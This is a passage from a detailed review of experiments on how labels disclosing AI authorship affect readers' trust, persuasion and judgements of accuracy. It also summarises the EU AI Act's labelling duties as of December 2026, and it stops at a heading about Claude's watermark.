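Exclusions also changed the result in a larger experiment on persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy. One group was told that an expert AI model wrote it, another that a human policy expert did, and a third saw no label. Among all participants, the argument shifted opinion by 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human one, on a 100-point scale (interval for the difference −2.89 to 0.80). Removing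 the people who didn't believe their label, 74 from the human group and 29 from the AI group, widened the gap to 1.82 points (−3.74 to 0.10). Perhaps including them had hidden a real penalty for the AI label. But if people who found the argument weak were more likely to doubt that an expert wrote it, removing them would have made the human label look more persuasive than it was.

Comparing all readers as originally assigned is safer. This measures the effect of printing a label, including on readers who overlook it, so it slightly understates the effect on those who notice. If 14% of readers miss a label and it has no effect on them, a true penalty of 0.20 points among those who notice shows up as 0.17, so a large penalty would still be visible.

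Recall questions are also an imperfect measure of who noticed the label. In an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 97.8% of people who saw an AI label before a chat said they remembered it, but so did 29.5% of the control group, who saw no label. If people who missed the label said "yes" as often as the control group did, about 97% noticed it. Correcting for these false positives matters more when fewer people say they remember the label. If only 60% had said "yes", the same assumption would mean that about 43% had noticed it.

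In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) found that UK adults poorly remembered where a news photo came from, although this finding concerns pictures rather than prose.

Eye-tracking avoids some of these problems because it records where people look. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, tracked 40 people on a research campus as they read news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. They told participants to read the notice about AI use before each article. Six still said afterwards that they had missed or not read it in at least one session, and the researchers excluded them.

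Among the rest, readers who saw a one-line notice spent 19% more time looking at the page than those who saw a detailed one. That time includes looking at the notice, and the detailed notice was much longer, so the extra time probably went to the article. Prajod and colleagues suggest that a short notice makes readers wonder what the AI did and search the text for clues. But they had usable eye-tracking data from only 30 people, so one group may have happened to contain slower readers. Six participants thought that people would skip the detailed notices, as they do cookie banners. The experiment lasted about an hour, which is too short to show whether readers pay less attention to either kind of notice as they get used to it.

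### The effort heuristic

Todasco and Cesare also asked how long the author had spent on the story, and here the label had a large effect. The typical estimate was 148 minutes under J. Taylor's name and 6 minutes under Claude's. These are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very long estimates. The ordinary average for J. Taylor was almost 19 hours.

Readers with no author line estimated 75 minutes, much closer to the figure for a human. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, this is the average we would expect if about 78% of these readers pictured a human author and 22% pictured an AI. They may instead all have pictured a fairly quick human writer. Either way, the estimate fits the idea that readers mostly assume a human author when nothing on the page suggests otherwise.

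The time estimates matter because of the effort heuristic, the habit of judging a work better when it seems to have taken more time or labour. This habit could produce a disclosure penalty because readers who find it hard to judge a story's quality may treat the time it seems to have taken as evidence, and so give it a lower rating when an AI label suggests it took almost no time.

The experiment provides strong evidence that the label changes the estimated time, but weaker evidence that the estimated time changes the rating. Among people who saw the AI label, those who gave longer estimates tended to enjoy the story more, with a correlation of 0.37, but their estimates account for only about 14% of the variation in enjoyment.

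Todasco and Cesare tried to calculate how much enjoyment the label cost by making the story seem quick to write. For *The Endless Summer*, the AI label lowered the logarithm of the estimated time by 2.48 compared with the human label, and each unit of that logarithm went with 0.40 more points of enjoyment:

expected loss = 2.48 × 0.40 ≈ 0.99 points

Yet people enjoyed this story about as much under either label, so the statistical model estimates that the AI label had a separate benefit of 1.11 points, which offset the expected loss. For *Firefly Summer*, the expected loss was 0.61 points and the actual difference was about the same, so the estimated separate benefit is close to zero.

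The figure of 0.40 may exaggerate the influence of effort on enjoyment. That is more likely than readers of one story being so impressed by a machine's writing that it cancelled a full point of lost enjoyment. People who enjoyed the story may have assumed it took a while to write, which would produce the same correlation even if effort had no influence on enjoyment. Readers may also judge effort by what is normal for the author. Twenty minutes is slow for Claude and fast for a novelist, so longer estimates could go with higher enjoyment under each label even if the huge gap between the labels makes no difference. An experimenter could test this by keeping the author label the same and telling readers different writing times.

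It is uncertain whether the effort heuristic applies to writing. Justin Kruger and colleagues, who named it in 2004, found that people rated a poem and a painting higher when they thought the work had taken longer. According to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications, a later team reproduced the result with paintings but not with the poem, and got mixed results when it tried the poem experiment again.

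When people judge whether AI use should be disclosed, they may care more about what the AI contributed than about how much effort the writer made. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, described imaginary cases of AI-assisted writing to 727 people and asked whether the writer should disclose the AI's help. Participants did not consider disclosure significantly more necessary when the writer had made little effort. They considered it more necessary when the AI had contributed something the writer could not have produced alone, or when much of its wording went straight into the final text. This doesn't refute the effort heuristic, since wanting to know about AI use is different from thinking less of the result.

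### Readers who like AI and readers who don't

Average ratings barely differed between the two labels, but Todasco and Cesare found that the label's effect on readers' willingness to recommend a story depended on their general attitude to AI. Readers whose attitude was one standard deviation more positive gave recommendation scores 1.17 points higher when the story was labelled as AI-written, but only 0.39 points higher when it was labelled as human-written.

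The average recommendation was about a third of a point lower under the AI label. If that was also the gap for a reader with average attitudes to AI, a reader one standard deviation more hostile would mark the AI-labelled story down by about 1.1 points, and one standard deviation more favourable would mark it up by about 0.45. Todasco and Cesare conclude more cautiously that the penalty disappears among favourable readers. The small average gap could therefore combine a substantial penalty from some readers with indifference or approval from others.

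If readers were divided in this way, their ratings should vary more under the AI label. They did, with a standard deviation of 1.54 compared with 1.28, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so something correlated with disliking AI, such as age, may be the cause.

Gallegos and colleagues tested whether the label's effect varied with five reader characteristics. Older people were about 3.1 points less persuaded when a text was labeled as written by AI than when it was labeled as written by a human. Experience with AI tools made no reliable difference, and neither did education, political party or knowledge of the policy. The researchers did not measure whether people liked AI, which may matter more than whether they had used it.

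General trust in AI did matter in an experiment on web searches. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on a debated health issue, with or without an AI summary. Summaries that described benefits changed people's attitudes more if they trusted AI. When summaries described harms, trust in AI was linked to larger changes in support for policies, but not in attitudes. Because the control group saw no summary, the experiment can't separate trust in the label from trust in what the summary said.

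### Trust in the writer

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, made AI involvement almost impossible to overlook. They had 261 people in Japan read several texts and rate the supposed author of each. They then told readers what percentage of the text AI had supposedly generated or edited, from 0% to 100%, highlighted those sentences, and asked for new ratings. GPT-4o had in fact drafted all the texts. The analysis covers 990 before-and-after evaluations across six kinds of writing.

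Ratings fell further as the disclosed share of AI writing rose. The table shows the average fall when the share was 50%, in points on a seven-point scale. The figures are calculated from the published model, on the assumption that the model measures the AI share relative to the average share. Without that assumption, the model would predict a steep loss of trust even when readers learned that AI had written none of the text.

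| Kind of writing | Trustworthiness | Caring | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting, such as a thank-you letter | 1.11 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Reflecting, such as a diary entry | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Describing, such as an encyclopedia entry | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Persuading, such as a campaign speech | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Exploring, such as an academic essay | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Imagining, such as a passage from a novel | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

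Trust fell most for letters and emails to another person, and the writer also seemed much less caring. Perceived competence fell least for these messages. Nakano and colleagues say that AI use increased it, but in their model, it still fell, though by less than for descriptive writing.

The average for persuasive writing may understate how much disclosing AI use damages an apology, because the researchers grouped an apology letter with a campaign speech and a comment on a news article. One participant who learned that AI was responsible for just 10% of the apology wrote, "I can't help but question whether it's truly sincere."

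In 103 comments explaining their ratings, participants complained that the writer had not done enough of the work, and 77 of those comments were about texts with a disclosed AI share of at least 50%. But in the largest group of comments, 183 in total, participants who had seen the highlighted sentences called the AI use appropriate or said it made no difference.

Readers with higher AI literacy lost less trust, but they still lost some. If the model uses standardised literacy scores, it predicts that trust in a descriptive text presented as entirely AI-written falls by about 1.6 points for a reader of average literacy and 1.4 for a reader one standard deviation above average. It is unclear which sort of literacy matters, because the main table lists the effect under confidence in detecting AI, while the appendix lists the same number under skill in using it. Participants rated themselves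 on both, and people often misjudge their ability to recognise AI, so the scales may partly measure comfort with the technology.

These results are compatible with the weak effect on Todasco and Cesare's stories. Trust fell least for imaginative writing, although the difference from descriptive writing was not reliable. Nakano and colleagues also asked about the writer, not the text, and a reader can think less of a novelist for using AI but still enjoy the novel. Their method probably enlarged the effect too, because people who rate the same writer before and after learning about the AI use may feel they ought to change their answer.

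### Telling indifference from approval

When an experiment finds no penalty and doesn't check whether people saw the label, we can't tell whether they missed it or didn't mind it. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports such a case, with computer code instead of prose. Reviewers rated programmers just as highly when a label disclosed AI use, and the experiment was large enough to detect the penalty that an earlier study had found. To find out whether anyone had noticed the label, the researchers searched the reviewers' optional comments and found mentions of AI in 28 of 238 comments on labelled code and 7 of 236 on unlabelled code. Some reviewers clearly noticed the label, but the rest may have overlooked it or thought it too ordinary to mention.

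Todasco and Cesare's question about writing time suggests a better way to check whether readers noticed the label. The question doesn't mention the label, but readers who took it in should give different estimates. The estimates differed greatly, so the people in their analysis had generally seen the label and drawn conclusions from it. Overlooking the label therefore can't explain their similar ratings. The remaining explanations are indifference, a mixture of approval and disapproval, or a penalty too small to detect.

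The clearest example of readers welcoming a label comes from a high school in Henan, China. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *See, trust, and interact*, showed 60 pupils social media posts with replies by AI bots, and news posts with AI-generated images. Some pupils saw no labels, some saw simple ones and some saw more detailed ones. Pupils who saw the words "AI social bots" beside the account's name trusted the bot more than pupils who saw no label, and were more willing to interact with it. On the news posts, the simple label "Image is AI-generated" lowered trust.

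Eye tracking showed that pupils looked at both kinds of label, so attention alone can't be used to predict whether a label will help or hurt. The pupils may have appreciated knowing whom they were talking to, while a made-up picture may have given them a reason to doubt the news. They may also have started with a better opinion of AI than readers elsewhere. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 87% of the Chinese public trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. The experiment had only 54 usable questionnaires across three groups and tested many outcomes, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

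## Personal messages with no label

A thank-you email or a dating profile usually comes with no statement about AI, so experiments that label the text can't show how people read one. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, therefore included a group of readers who heard nothing about AI until they had rated the sender. ChatGPT had written the messages, but these readers thought as highly of the sender as people who believed a human had written every word.

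The 2025 preprint covers one experiment with 647 American adults. The version published in the journal Computers in Human Behavior in 2026 adds a second experiment with 654 participants.

### Four emails from Alex

In the first experiment, each participant imagined receiving an email of about 230 words from someone called Alex. There were four versions, and each participant saw one:

- A close friend thanks the participant for a month of help with a broken leg.
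- A stranger applies to be the family's nanny.
- A stranger applies for a job as a data analyst.
- A colleague comments on a draft marketing proposal.

The instructions did not mention AI. After reading the email, about a quarter of the participants, chosen at random, rated Alex immediately. The others first read a short description of AI chatbots. Some then learned that Alex had written the email alone, and others that Alex had generated all of it with a chatbot and changed nothing. The last group had to imagine being unsure which had happened.

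Participants rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence. Zhu and Molnar standardised the ratings and averaged them, so a score of 0 is average for the scenario.

| What readers learned | Average impression of Alex | Difference from the first row, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Alex wrote the email | 0.39 | – |
| Nothing | 0.43 | 0.07 higher |
| It could be either | 0.13 | 0.43 lower |
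| AI wrote the email | −0.94 | 1.69 lower |

A gap of 1.69 standard deviations is very large. A randomly chosen reader from the first row would have a better opinion of Alex than one from the last row about 88% of the time. One participant who knew about the chatbot described Alex as "lazy and insincere". In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, readers rated Claude's short stories only 0.14 standard deviations lower when the stories were labeled as AI-written than when they were labeled as human-written.

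This is probably partly because these participants were judging a person and not a text. Alex's use of AI was also as extreme as it could be. PsyPost's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* describes a study of workplace emails in which about 40% of participants considered supervisors sincere when they had used a lot of AI help, compared with over 80% when they had used a little.

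The uninformed readers were assigned to their group at random, so they would presumably have reacted just as badly to the news about the chatbot. But they showed no sign of allowing for the possibility that a chatbot was involved. At the limit of the 95% confidence interval, their true average would be only about 0.08 points below that of readers who knew Alex had written the email.

Alex's name at the bottom of the email may have encouraged this, because a signature is a sort of author label. Readers who saw Claude's stories with no author line had no such hint, and their estimates of writing time fell between the estimates for a human author and those for an AI author.

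### When the message could be either

Readers who learned that the email could have been written by either a person or AI rated Alex 0.30 points lower than the uninformed readers did (0.17 to 0.42), a difference of 0.51 standard deviations. Mentioning AI should have changed little if the uninformed readers had already considered it. The difference therefore suggests that most of them had not thought about AI at all, as expected if readers assume by default that a person wrote the message.

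Zhu and Molnar also estimated how strong the doubt was. They assumed that an uncertain reader's impression is a weighted average of the impressions that readers form when they know the answer, with the weights given by how likely each answer seems. The implied chance of AI authorship is then:

(0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.195

The unrounded averages give 19.4%. The confidence interval for the numerator gives a range of about 10% to 29%. By the same calculation, the uninformed readers behaved as if the chance was at most about 6%.

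Zhu and Molnar describe even the reminded readers' impressions as "overly positive", and point out that 45.7% of participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But that is a share of people, not messages. Participants had used AI for messages on an average of 2.25 of the 14 days (16%), and they probably wrote some messages without it on those days too. So 19% is not a naive guess for an ordinary message, although AI use may be more common for long, polished emails.

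The reminded readers picked up surprisingly little from the email itself. In the version about the broken leg, Alex begins "My Dearest Friend" and compares the reader to a ray of sunshine. A frequent user as skilled as Russell and colleagues' experts might well have recognised ChatGPT's style if asked.

The uninformed readers are better described as naive. The model predicts a score of about 0.18 for readers who give the email even a 16% chance of being AI-written, but these readers scored 0.43.

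However, the "could be either" condition explicitly told participants to imagine being uncertain, and some may have rated Alex lower because they thought the researchers wanted them to. They had also just read that AI text can be "indistinguishable from human-written text", which the uninformed readers learned only later. A passing mention of AI might produce less doubt. Even this strong prompt had no reliable effect on the first impressions that participants wrote in their own words, which were about as positive as the uninformed readers' comments.

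### The second experiment

Zhu and Molnar repeated the test seven months later to see whether people had become more sceptical as AI grew more familiar. The new scenarios included a social media post about an internship, text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner, and a dating profile (Dolan, 2026, *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages*). Participants also estimated how much time and mental effort the sender had put in and how accurately the text reflected the sender's feelings.

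People who knew that AI had written the text gave lower ratings on all of these questions. Readers who were told nothing about authorship assumed as much mental effort as those who knew that a human had written it. In the researchers' analysis, lower ratings of effort and accuracy completely explained the penalty for using AI. But as with Todasco and Cesare's time estimates, readers may have assumed little effort because they disliked the sender.

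The second experiment also had a "could be either" group, but it is uncertain whether the reminder had the same effect. Dolan reports that the experiment "fully replicated" the first, but gives no effect sizes or separate result for this group. Molnar's article for a general audience, *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive*, gives no separate result for it either. The reminder effect of 0.51 standard deviations therefore comes from the first experiment alone.

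A separate study from China provides evidence that reminding people about AI can make them doubt a message. Cao and Li tested an apology on 546 people and a thank-you letter on 561, according to the Korean article *Why do recipients feel less sincerity in an AI-written apology?* (Lee, 2026). The participants, mostly students, imagined being the instructor or teacher who received the message. Participants who had first watched a 90-second video about the use of AI in everyday conversation were more suspicious of a message that contained no sign of AI, and so found it less sincere. In the thank-you experiment, the suspicion also made them less willing to return the kindness.

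The video was closer to a reminder than Zhu and Molnar's instruction was, because it concerned AI use in general rather than this particular sender. Participants may still have inferred from it what the study was about, whereas someone who reads a news story about chatbots at breakfast and an email at noon might not connect the two.

### People who use AI themselves

Molnar found that frequent AI users were no more sceptical than other people, despite expecting them to be. Someone who drafts messages with ChatGPT has an obvious reason to wonder whether others do the same. But people who used AI at least every other day formed essentially the same impressions as everyone else when they didn't know whether the sender had used AI. When they knew the sender had used it, they judged the sender slightly less harshly than other people did.

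This result is imprecise. In the first experiment, 22% of participants used AI that often. If the share was similar in the second, the two uninformed groups together had only about 70 frequent users and about 250 other people. The margin of error for the difference between frequent users and the others would be roughly a quarter of a standard deviation either way. By the earlier calculation, frequent users could have responded as if there was up to about a 15% chance that AI wrote the message. They clearly didn't treat every message as AI-written, but the experiment could have missed occasional doubts.

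In the first experiment, participants who used AI more gave higher estimates of how many other people used it for messages, but they evidently did not apply this belief to Alex. PsyPost's *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* also reports that people expect others to use AI communication tools more than they would themselves. So a person can know that many people send AI-written messages and still not suspect the one they are reading.

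On average, participants guessed that 42.4% of Americans had ever used AI to write or edit a message, but that only 34.0% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues had. Zhu and Molnar think people underestimate AI use, because the share of participants who had used it for messages in a two-week period was higher than the share of Americans they guessed had ever done so. This comparison is shaky, since people who take paid surveys online may use AI more than other Americans do.

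### Other explanations

The first experiment gives some evidence that the uninformed readers' lack of suspicion was not due to ignorance of AI's ability to write such an email. About 72% of participants had used a chatbot in the previous two weeks, and those who rated their knowledge of AI highly did not form different impressions of Alex. But few of them may ever have received a convincing personal message and later discovered that a chatbot wrote it. Zhu and Molnar suggest that people might need that experience before they become suspicious.

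Another possibility is that readers thought of AI but politely gave Alex the benefit of the doubt, because wrongly accusing a friend of sending a chatbot's thanks could do more harm than believing a fake. But polite readers should have been just as generous after the reminder, and they were less so. Politeness may instead explain why the reminder had such a modest effect, if reminded readers put the chance of AI authorship above 19% but marked Alex down by less than their suspicion warranted. Asking them directly for a percentage would have helped to settle this.

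People may also want to believe that their friends write their own messages. If so, the implied chance of AI authorship should be lower for emails from a friend or colleague than for emails from strangers. It averaged about 19% for both the familiar senders (18.4% for the friend and 20.2% for the colleague) and the two job applicants (23.8% and 14.3%). These results do not suggest that closeness mattered, although a small difference could be hidden with only about 40 readers in each version of each group.

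Inattention fits the results better than any of these explanations. Researchers could check this more directly, because participants wrote down their first impression of Alex before giving any ratings, and the data are public. The preprint analyses only how positive their words were. Counting how many uninformed readers mentioned AI would show how often it came to mind, though it would miss people who thought of AI but didn't think it worth writing down.

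The experiment's low stakes are harder to dismiss, since no participant would actually leave a child with Alex. The cover letter aroused the least suspicion of the four emails, but Molnar writes that employers have already begun to give cover letters less weight because so many applicants use AI. Hiring managers read these letters as part of their job and face the consequences of a bad hire, while most of the participants were only role-playing human resources staff.

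Real stakes may affect the penalty as well as the suspicion. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* describes two experiments in which people played a trust game for real money. Knowing that a partner wrote with AI mostly didn't reduce their trust. The paper suggests that people may already expect others to use AI, so they learn nothing new from disclosure. That can't be true of Zhu and Molnar's uninformed readers, because disclosure made a huge difference in their experiment. But a player deciding what to do with money may care mainly about whether the partner will cooperate, while someone reading a thank-you letter cares whether the gratitude is real.

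### What real correspondence would add

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which real friends or colleagues received personal messages, some of them AI-written, without knowing that AI was being studied. The closest is an older study of live conversations, *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023), in which some participants could use "smart replies", short responses suggested by an algorithm. People who thought their partner was using more of them considered that partner less cooperative and more dominant. However, the researchers could not assign suspicion at random, and people may have suspected a partner of using smart replies because that partner seemed cold.

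The participants had never read anything else by Alex, so they couldn't notice, as a friend would, that "My Dearest Friend" was an odd greeting from someone who usually writes "hey". Real recipients might therefore be more suspicious than these experiments suggest.

People also receive more than one message, whereas Zhu and Molnar's first experiment showed each person a single email, with nothing to compare it to. Flanagan, the Illinois professor, had no doubts until she could compare several apologies. *AI-Mediated Communication*, an early study of Airbnb profiles, found that readers mistrusted hosts whose profiles they thought were AI-written, but only when they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

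A field experiment could ask volunteers to send thank-you notes to people they know, and randomly assign half of them to use a chatbot. The recipients would have agreed in advance to take part in a study of friendship, and would answer questions about the sender before anyone mentioned AI. The researchers could then ask whether anything about the note had seemed unusual, and only afterwards whether the recipient had suspected AI. Checking whether recipients challenged the sender would not be enough, because some may wonder without asking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that only 31% of people directly ask whether they are dealing with an AI when the situation is ambiguous.

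Some of the notes should also be unpleasant. All four of Alex's emails were friendly or polite, and *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* (Dunn, 2026) reports that people question the authenticity of positive AI-written messages more than negative ones. A penalty measured on thank-you notes may not predict well how people would react to an AI-written complaint.

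## AI labels on health, news and political posts

Someone who reads health advice on social media mainly needs to know whether it is true. In an experiment in China, an AI label made false posts more believable and true posts less so, although supporters of such labels hope they will make readers more careful about false claims.

### True and false posts in the style of Weibo

The experiment ran from March to May 2024 with 433 participants. Each read eight short posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. The posts, four true and four false, covered food safety and disease prevention. The researchers had GPT-4 write the true posts from corrections on an official Chinese website that debunks rumours, and the false posts from the rumours themselves.

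Every post was AI-written, but only some carried a red notice: "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". The survey software assigned the notice at random. Participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

The notice lowered the ratings of true posts by 0.209 points. The effect on false posts has to come from the interaction, which measures how differently the notice affected the two kinds of post. The published coefficient of 0.922 appears to be this interaction. If so, the notice raised the ratings of false posts by:

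0.922 − 0.209 ≈ 0.71 points

The paper's description of the coefficient is ambiguous, but its significance test for the interaction (F = 213.91, on about 3,460 ratings) also suggests an effect of roughly this size.

Suppose that without the notice, true posts average 3.8 and false ones 2.0, which would fit the researchers' criteria for choosing the posts. With the notice, the averages would be about 3.6 and 2.7, half as far apart. If the notice had only made readers warier, both averages would have fallen. In signal detection terms, the result looks more like a loss of ability to tell true posts from false ones (d′) than a shift in the threshold for believing a post.

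The researchers had predicted that the notice would help true posts and hurt false ones, the opposite of what they found. Afterwards, they suggested that two stereotypes might explain the result. People think of machines as objective, so the notice may make a false claim that sounds factual more credible. People also think of AI as cold, so the notice may make a careful explanation seem worse. The experiment measured neither belief, and it is unclear why readers would apply the first stereotype to the false posts and the second to the true ones. Style may be part of the answer, because the researchers told GPT-4 to imitate pseudoscience in the false posts and to explain a scientific argument conversationally in the true ones.

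Alternatively, the notice may have made people less sure of their judgement, so they gave ratings closer to the middle of the scale. That would also lower the ratings of true posts and raise those of false ones. But in the example above, the ratings of false posts move about 70% of the way to the midpoint and those of true posts only about a quarter of the way, so this can't be the whole explanation. The word "detected" may also have suggested that somebody had checked the post.

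Readers with more negative views of AI marked true posts down more for carrying the notice. Among these readers, the notice also gave false posts about food a smaller boost, but there was no such pattern for false posts about disease.

Each post appeared both with and without the notice, so differences in how convincing the posts were can't explain the result. But the notice may have had an unusual effect on one or two of the four false posts, and the researchers concede that eight posts are too few to detect this reliably. They also told participants in advance that some posts were incorrect and removed usernames, likes and comments, which left the notice as almost the only clue to a post's source. The Chinese public trusts AI far more than the American public does, so the boost for false posts may not occur elsewhere.

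### A British news article and American policy messages

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested an AI label on 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited through randomly chosen addresses. In mid-2024, participants read what looked like a BBC News article about universal basic income, a regular payment people receive whether or not they work. For half of them, the article ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and a small icon.

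The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale, close to the drop for true posts in China. It also lowered interest in learning more about the policy by 0.096 on a four-point scale. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on general concern about online misinformation. The p-value for support implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.11 to 0.06 points, which rules out all but a small change.

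Half of the participants had first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in news. Wang and colleagues expected this to make the label more damaging, but the accuracy penalty was 0.16 points smaller among these people, at about 0.08 compared with about 0.24 for those who hadn't read it. The researchers suggest that the explanation made AI seem more normal. If so, the penalty may have shrunk since 2024, when 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure. But the team tested several such combinations, so this result could be due to chance.

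Gallegos and colleagues measured persuasion more directly by asking people for their opinion of a policy before and after they read a message about it. Few people had firm views on the four policies, which included salaries for college athletes and research on geoengineering. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

The AI label made little difference compared with the human label, as described earlier. Comparing it with no label is more relevant to a labelling law, because human-written text would normally be unlabelled. Messages with the AI label were 0.11 points more persuasive than unlabelled ones (−1.73 to 1.96). At the lower limit, the label would reduce a message's effect by less than a fifth.

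The table gives the effects on perceived accuracy or credibility as a share of each scale's full range.

| Text | Effect of the AI label on perceived accuracy or credibility | Effect on support for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| True health posts, China | 5% lower | Not measured |
| False health posts, China | About 18% higher | Not measured |
| News article, Britain | 4% lower | None detected |
| Policy messages, United States | None detected | None detected |

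The American and British results may differ because the labels were worded differently. Gallegos and colleagues attributed the messages to an "expert" AI model, while Wang and colleagues named ChatGPT.

It is less obvious why the British label lowered perceived accuracy but not support. Wang and colleagues suggest that support depends on settled political views, which one article is unlikely to change. That can't explain the American result, because those readers did change their minds and the label still made no difference. Any effect on opinion may have been too small to detect. If perceived accuracy fell by 6% and persuasion fell in proportion, a message that moved opinion by 9.74 points would move it by about 9.2, a difference that could easily have gone undetected in the American experiment.

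Earlier experiments gave mixed results too. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the research, describes one in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI than when they were labeled as written by a human, especially a human expert. In another, people liked vaccine messages less when the label named an AI than when it named an authority such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI authorship from the effect of authority, since an unknown person would also have less authority than a public health agency.

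Neither the British nor the American experiment included false versions of the text, and the American researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages by hand. So these results can't show whether labels help readers reject false claims, and the Chinese finding on false posts still needs to be replicated elsewhere.

### Why origin is a poor guide to accuracy

An AI label is useful evidence about accuracy only if AI-written posts are true more or less often than other posts. Suppose 600 of 1,000 posts are true and 400 are false, and that AI wrote half of each kind. If every AI-written post has a label:

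| | True | False | Share that is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| Unlabelled | 300 | 200 | 60% |

The label does not indicate whether a post is true. A reader who believed every post would be right about 600 of them, while one who believed only the unlabelled posts would be right about 500, accepting 300 true posts and rejecting 200 false ones.

Labels would give readers some information about whether a post is true if liars used AI more than honest writers did. Suppose 600 of 1,000 posts are true, and AI wrote 40% of the true posts and 60% of the false ones. If every AI-written post were labelled, half of the labelled posts would be true, compared with 69% of the unlabelled ones. But people who spread false claims on purpose are also less likely to label them. If AI wrote half of each kind, and honest publishers labelled 90% of their AI-written posts while dishonest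 ones labelled 10%, 270 true posts and 20 false ones would have labels. About 93% of labelled posts would then be true, compared with 46% of the rest, so readers would be wrong to trust labelled posts less.

Wang and colleagues raise a related worry that readers may trust a false post more when it has no label, apparently because they assume a person wrote it. None of the three experiments tested this with a mix of honest and missing labels.

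### The case for labelling anyway

Labels can have a purpose other than improving accuracy. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026), in *Understanding AI transparency*, distinguish labels that only tell people AI played a role from labels meant to improve their judgement or give them more control. Someone may want to know that a model wrote a political argument for the same reason they want to know who paid for an advertisement, even if the argument is sound.

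By this standard, the label in the American experiment worked well. Only 31% of readers who saw no label thought that AI had written the message, while 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it. (According to *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026), the published version gives 92%, which is about the average for the AI and human labels.) A label works only if people notice it, and they don't always notice it outside an experiment.

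Readers' right to know who wrote something is also a reason to make labels precise. Helberger and colleagues warn that readers often take "AI-generated" to mean that AI did everything, even when a person wrote the text and AI only edited it. They suggest saying how AI was used, which sources it drew on and what editorial standards apply. They also suggest tools for filtering out AI-written text for people who want more control.

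Labels and hidden marks can also help investigators trace a source. For example, hundreds of accounts that appear to belong to different citizens might post similar comments about a law. Evidence that one company's model wrote them all could reveal an organised campaign. Even if the comments were accurate, they would not show what hundreds of citizens think.

Labeling AI text respects readers' right to know, but it hurts honest publishers if readers wrongly treat the label as a warning. The British penalty was small, and some people may consider it acceptable for the sake of disclosure. Labels that penalize true posts and boost false ones, as in China, would be much harder to defend.

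### What EU law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act creates two duties for AI-written text, set out in the European Commission's *Article 50*. Companies that provide generative AI systems must mark the output in a way that software can detect, though the marks can be invisible to readers. Organisations and professionals who use such systems must tell readers when they publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest. This second duty covers much less text, but it requires a clear notice that readers see no later than the text itself.

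Both duties have exemptions. Providers need not mark output when the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied. Publishers need not label text that has gone through human review or editorial control if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Legally authorised uses in fighting crime are also exempt.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a reviewer must examine the substance of the text and know the subject, so a spelling check is not enough. Matters of public interest include politics, public health and consumer safety. The law does not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

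A company that publishes unreviewed ChatGPT advice about heart disease must therefore label it. If a doctor properly checks the advice and the company takes editorial responsibility, it can omit the label. Someone who posts an AI-written rumour about carcinogens from a personal account has no duty to label it, even though the Chinese experiment tested this sort of false claim. A thank-you email like Alex's needs no label either.

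Because the law exempts AI-written text that has been properly reviewed, the label is slightly more informative about accuracy. A publisher who labels only what the law requires will label only the AI-written text that nobody has properly checked. Readers would have some reason to be wary of that text, because it wasn't reviewed rather than because AI wrote it. They can't tell this from the words "AI-generated", and they can't assume that unlabelled text has been reviewed, since people can publish their own unchecked writing without a label.

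Both duties began on 2 August 2026. The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking output. That extension has now ended and never applied to publishers' duty to label. Publishers don't have to go back and label text generated before August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

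The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes how companies can comply. Independent experts wrote the code, which appeared in June 2026. Its two sections cover marking by providers and labelling by publishers, who may use an EU icon. Signing is voluntary and adds no legal duties, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. By 18 November, the Commission had listed 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

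### Claude's hidden watermark

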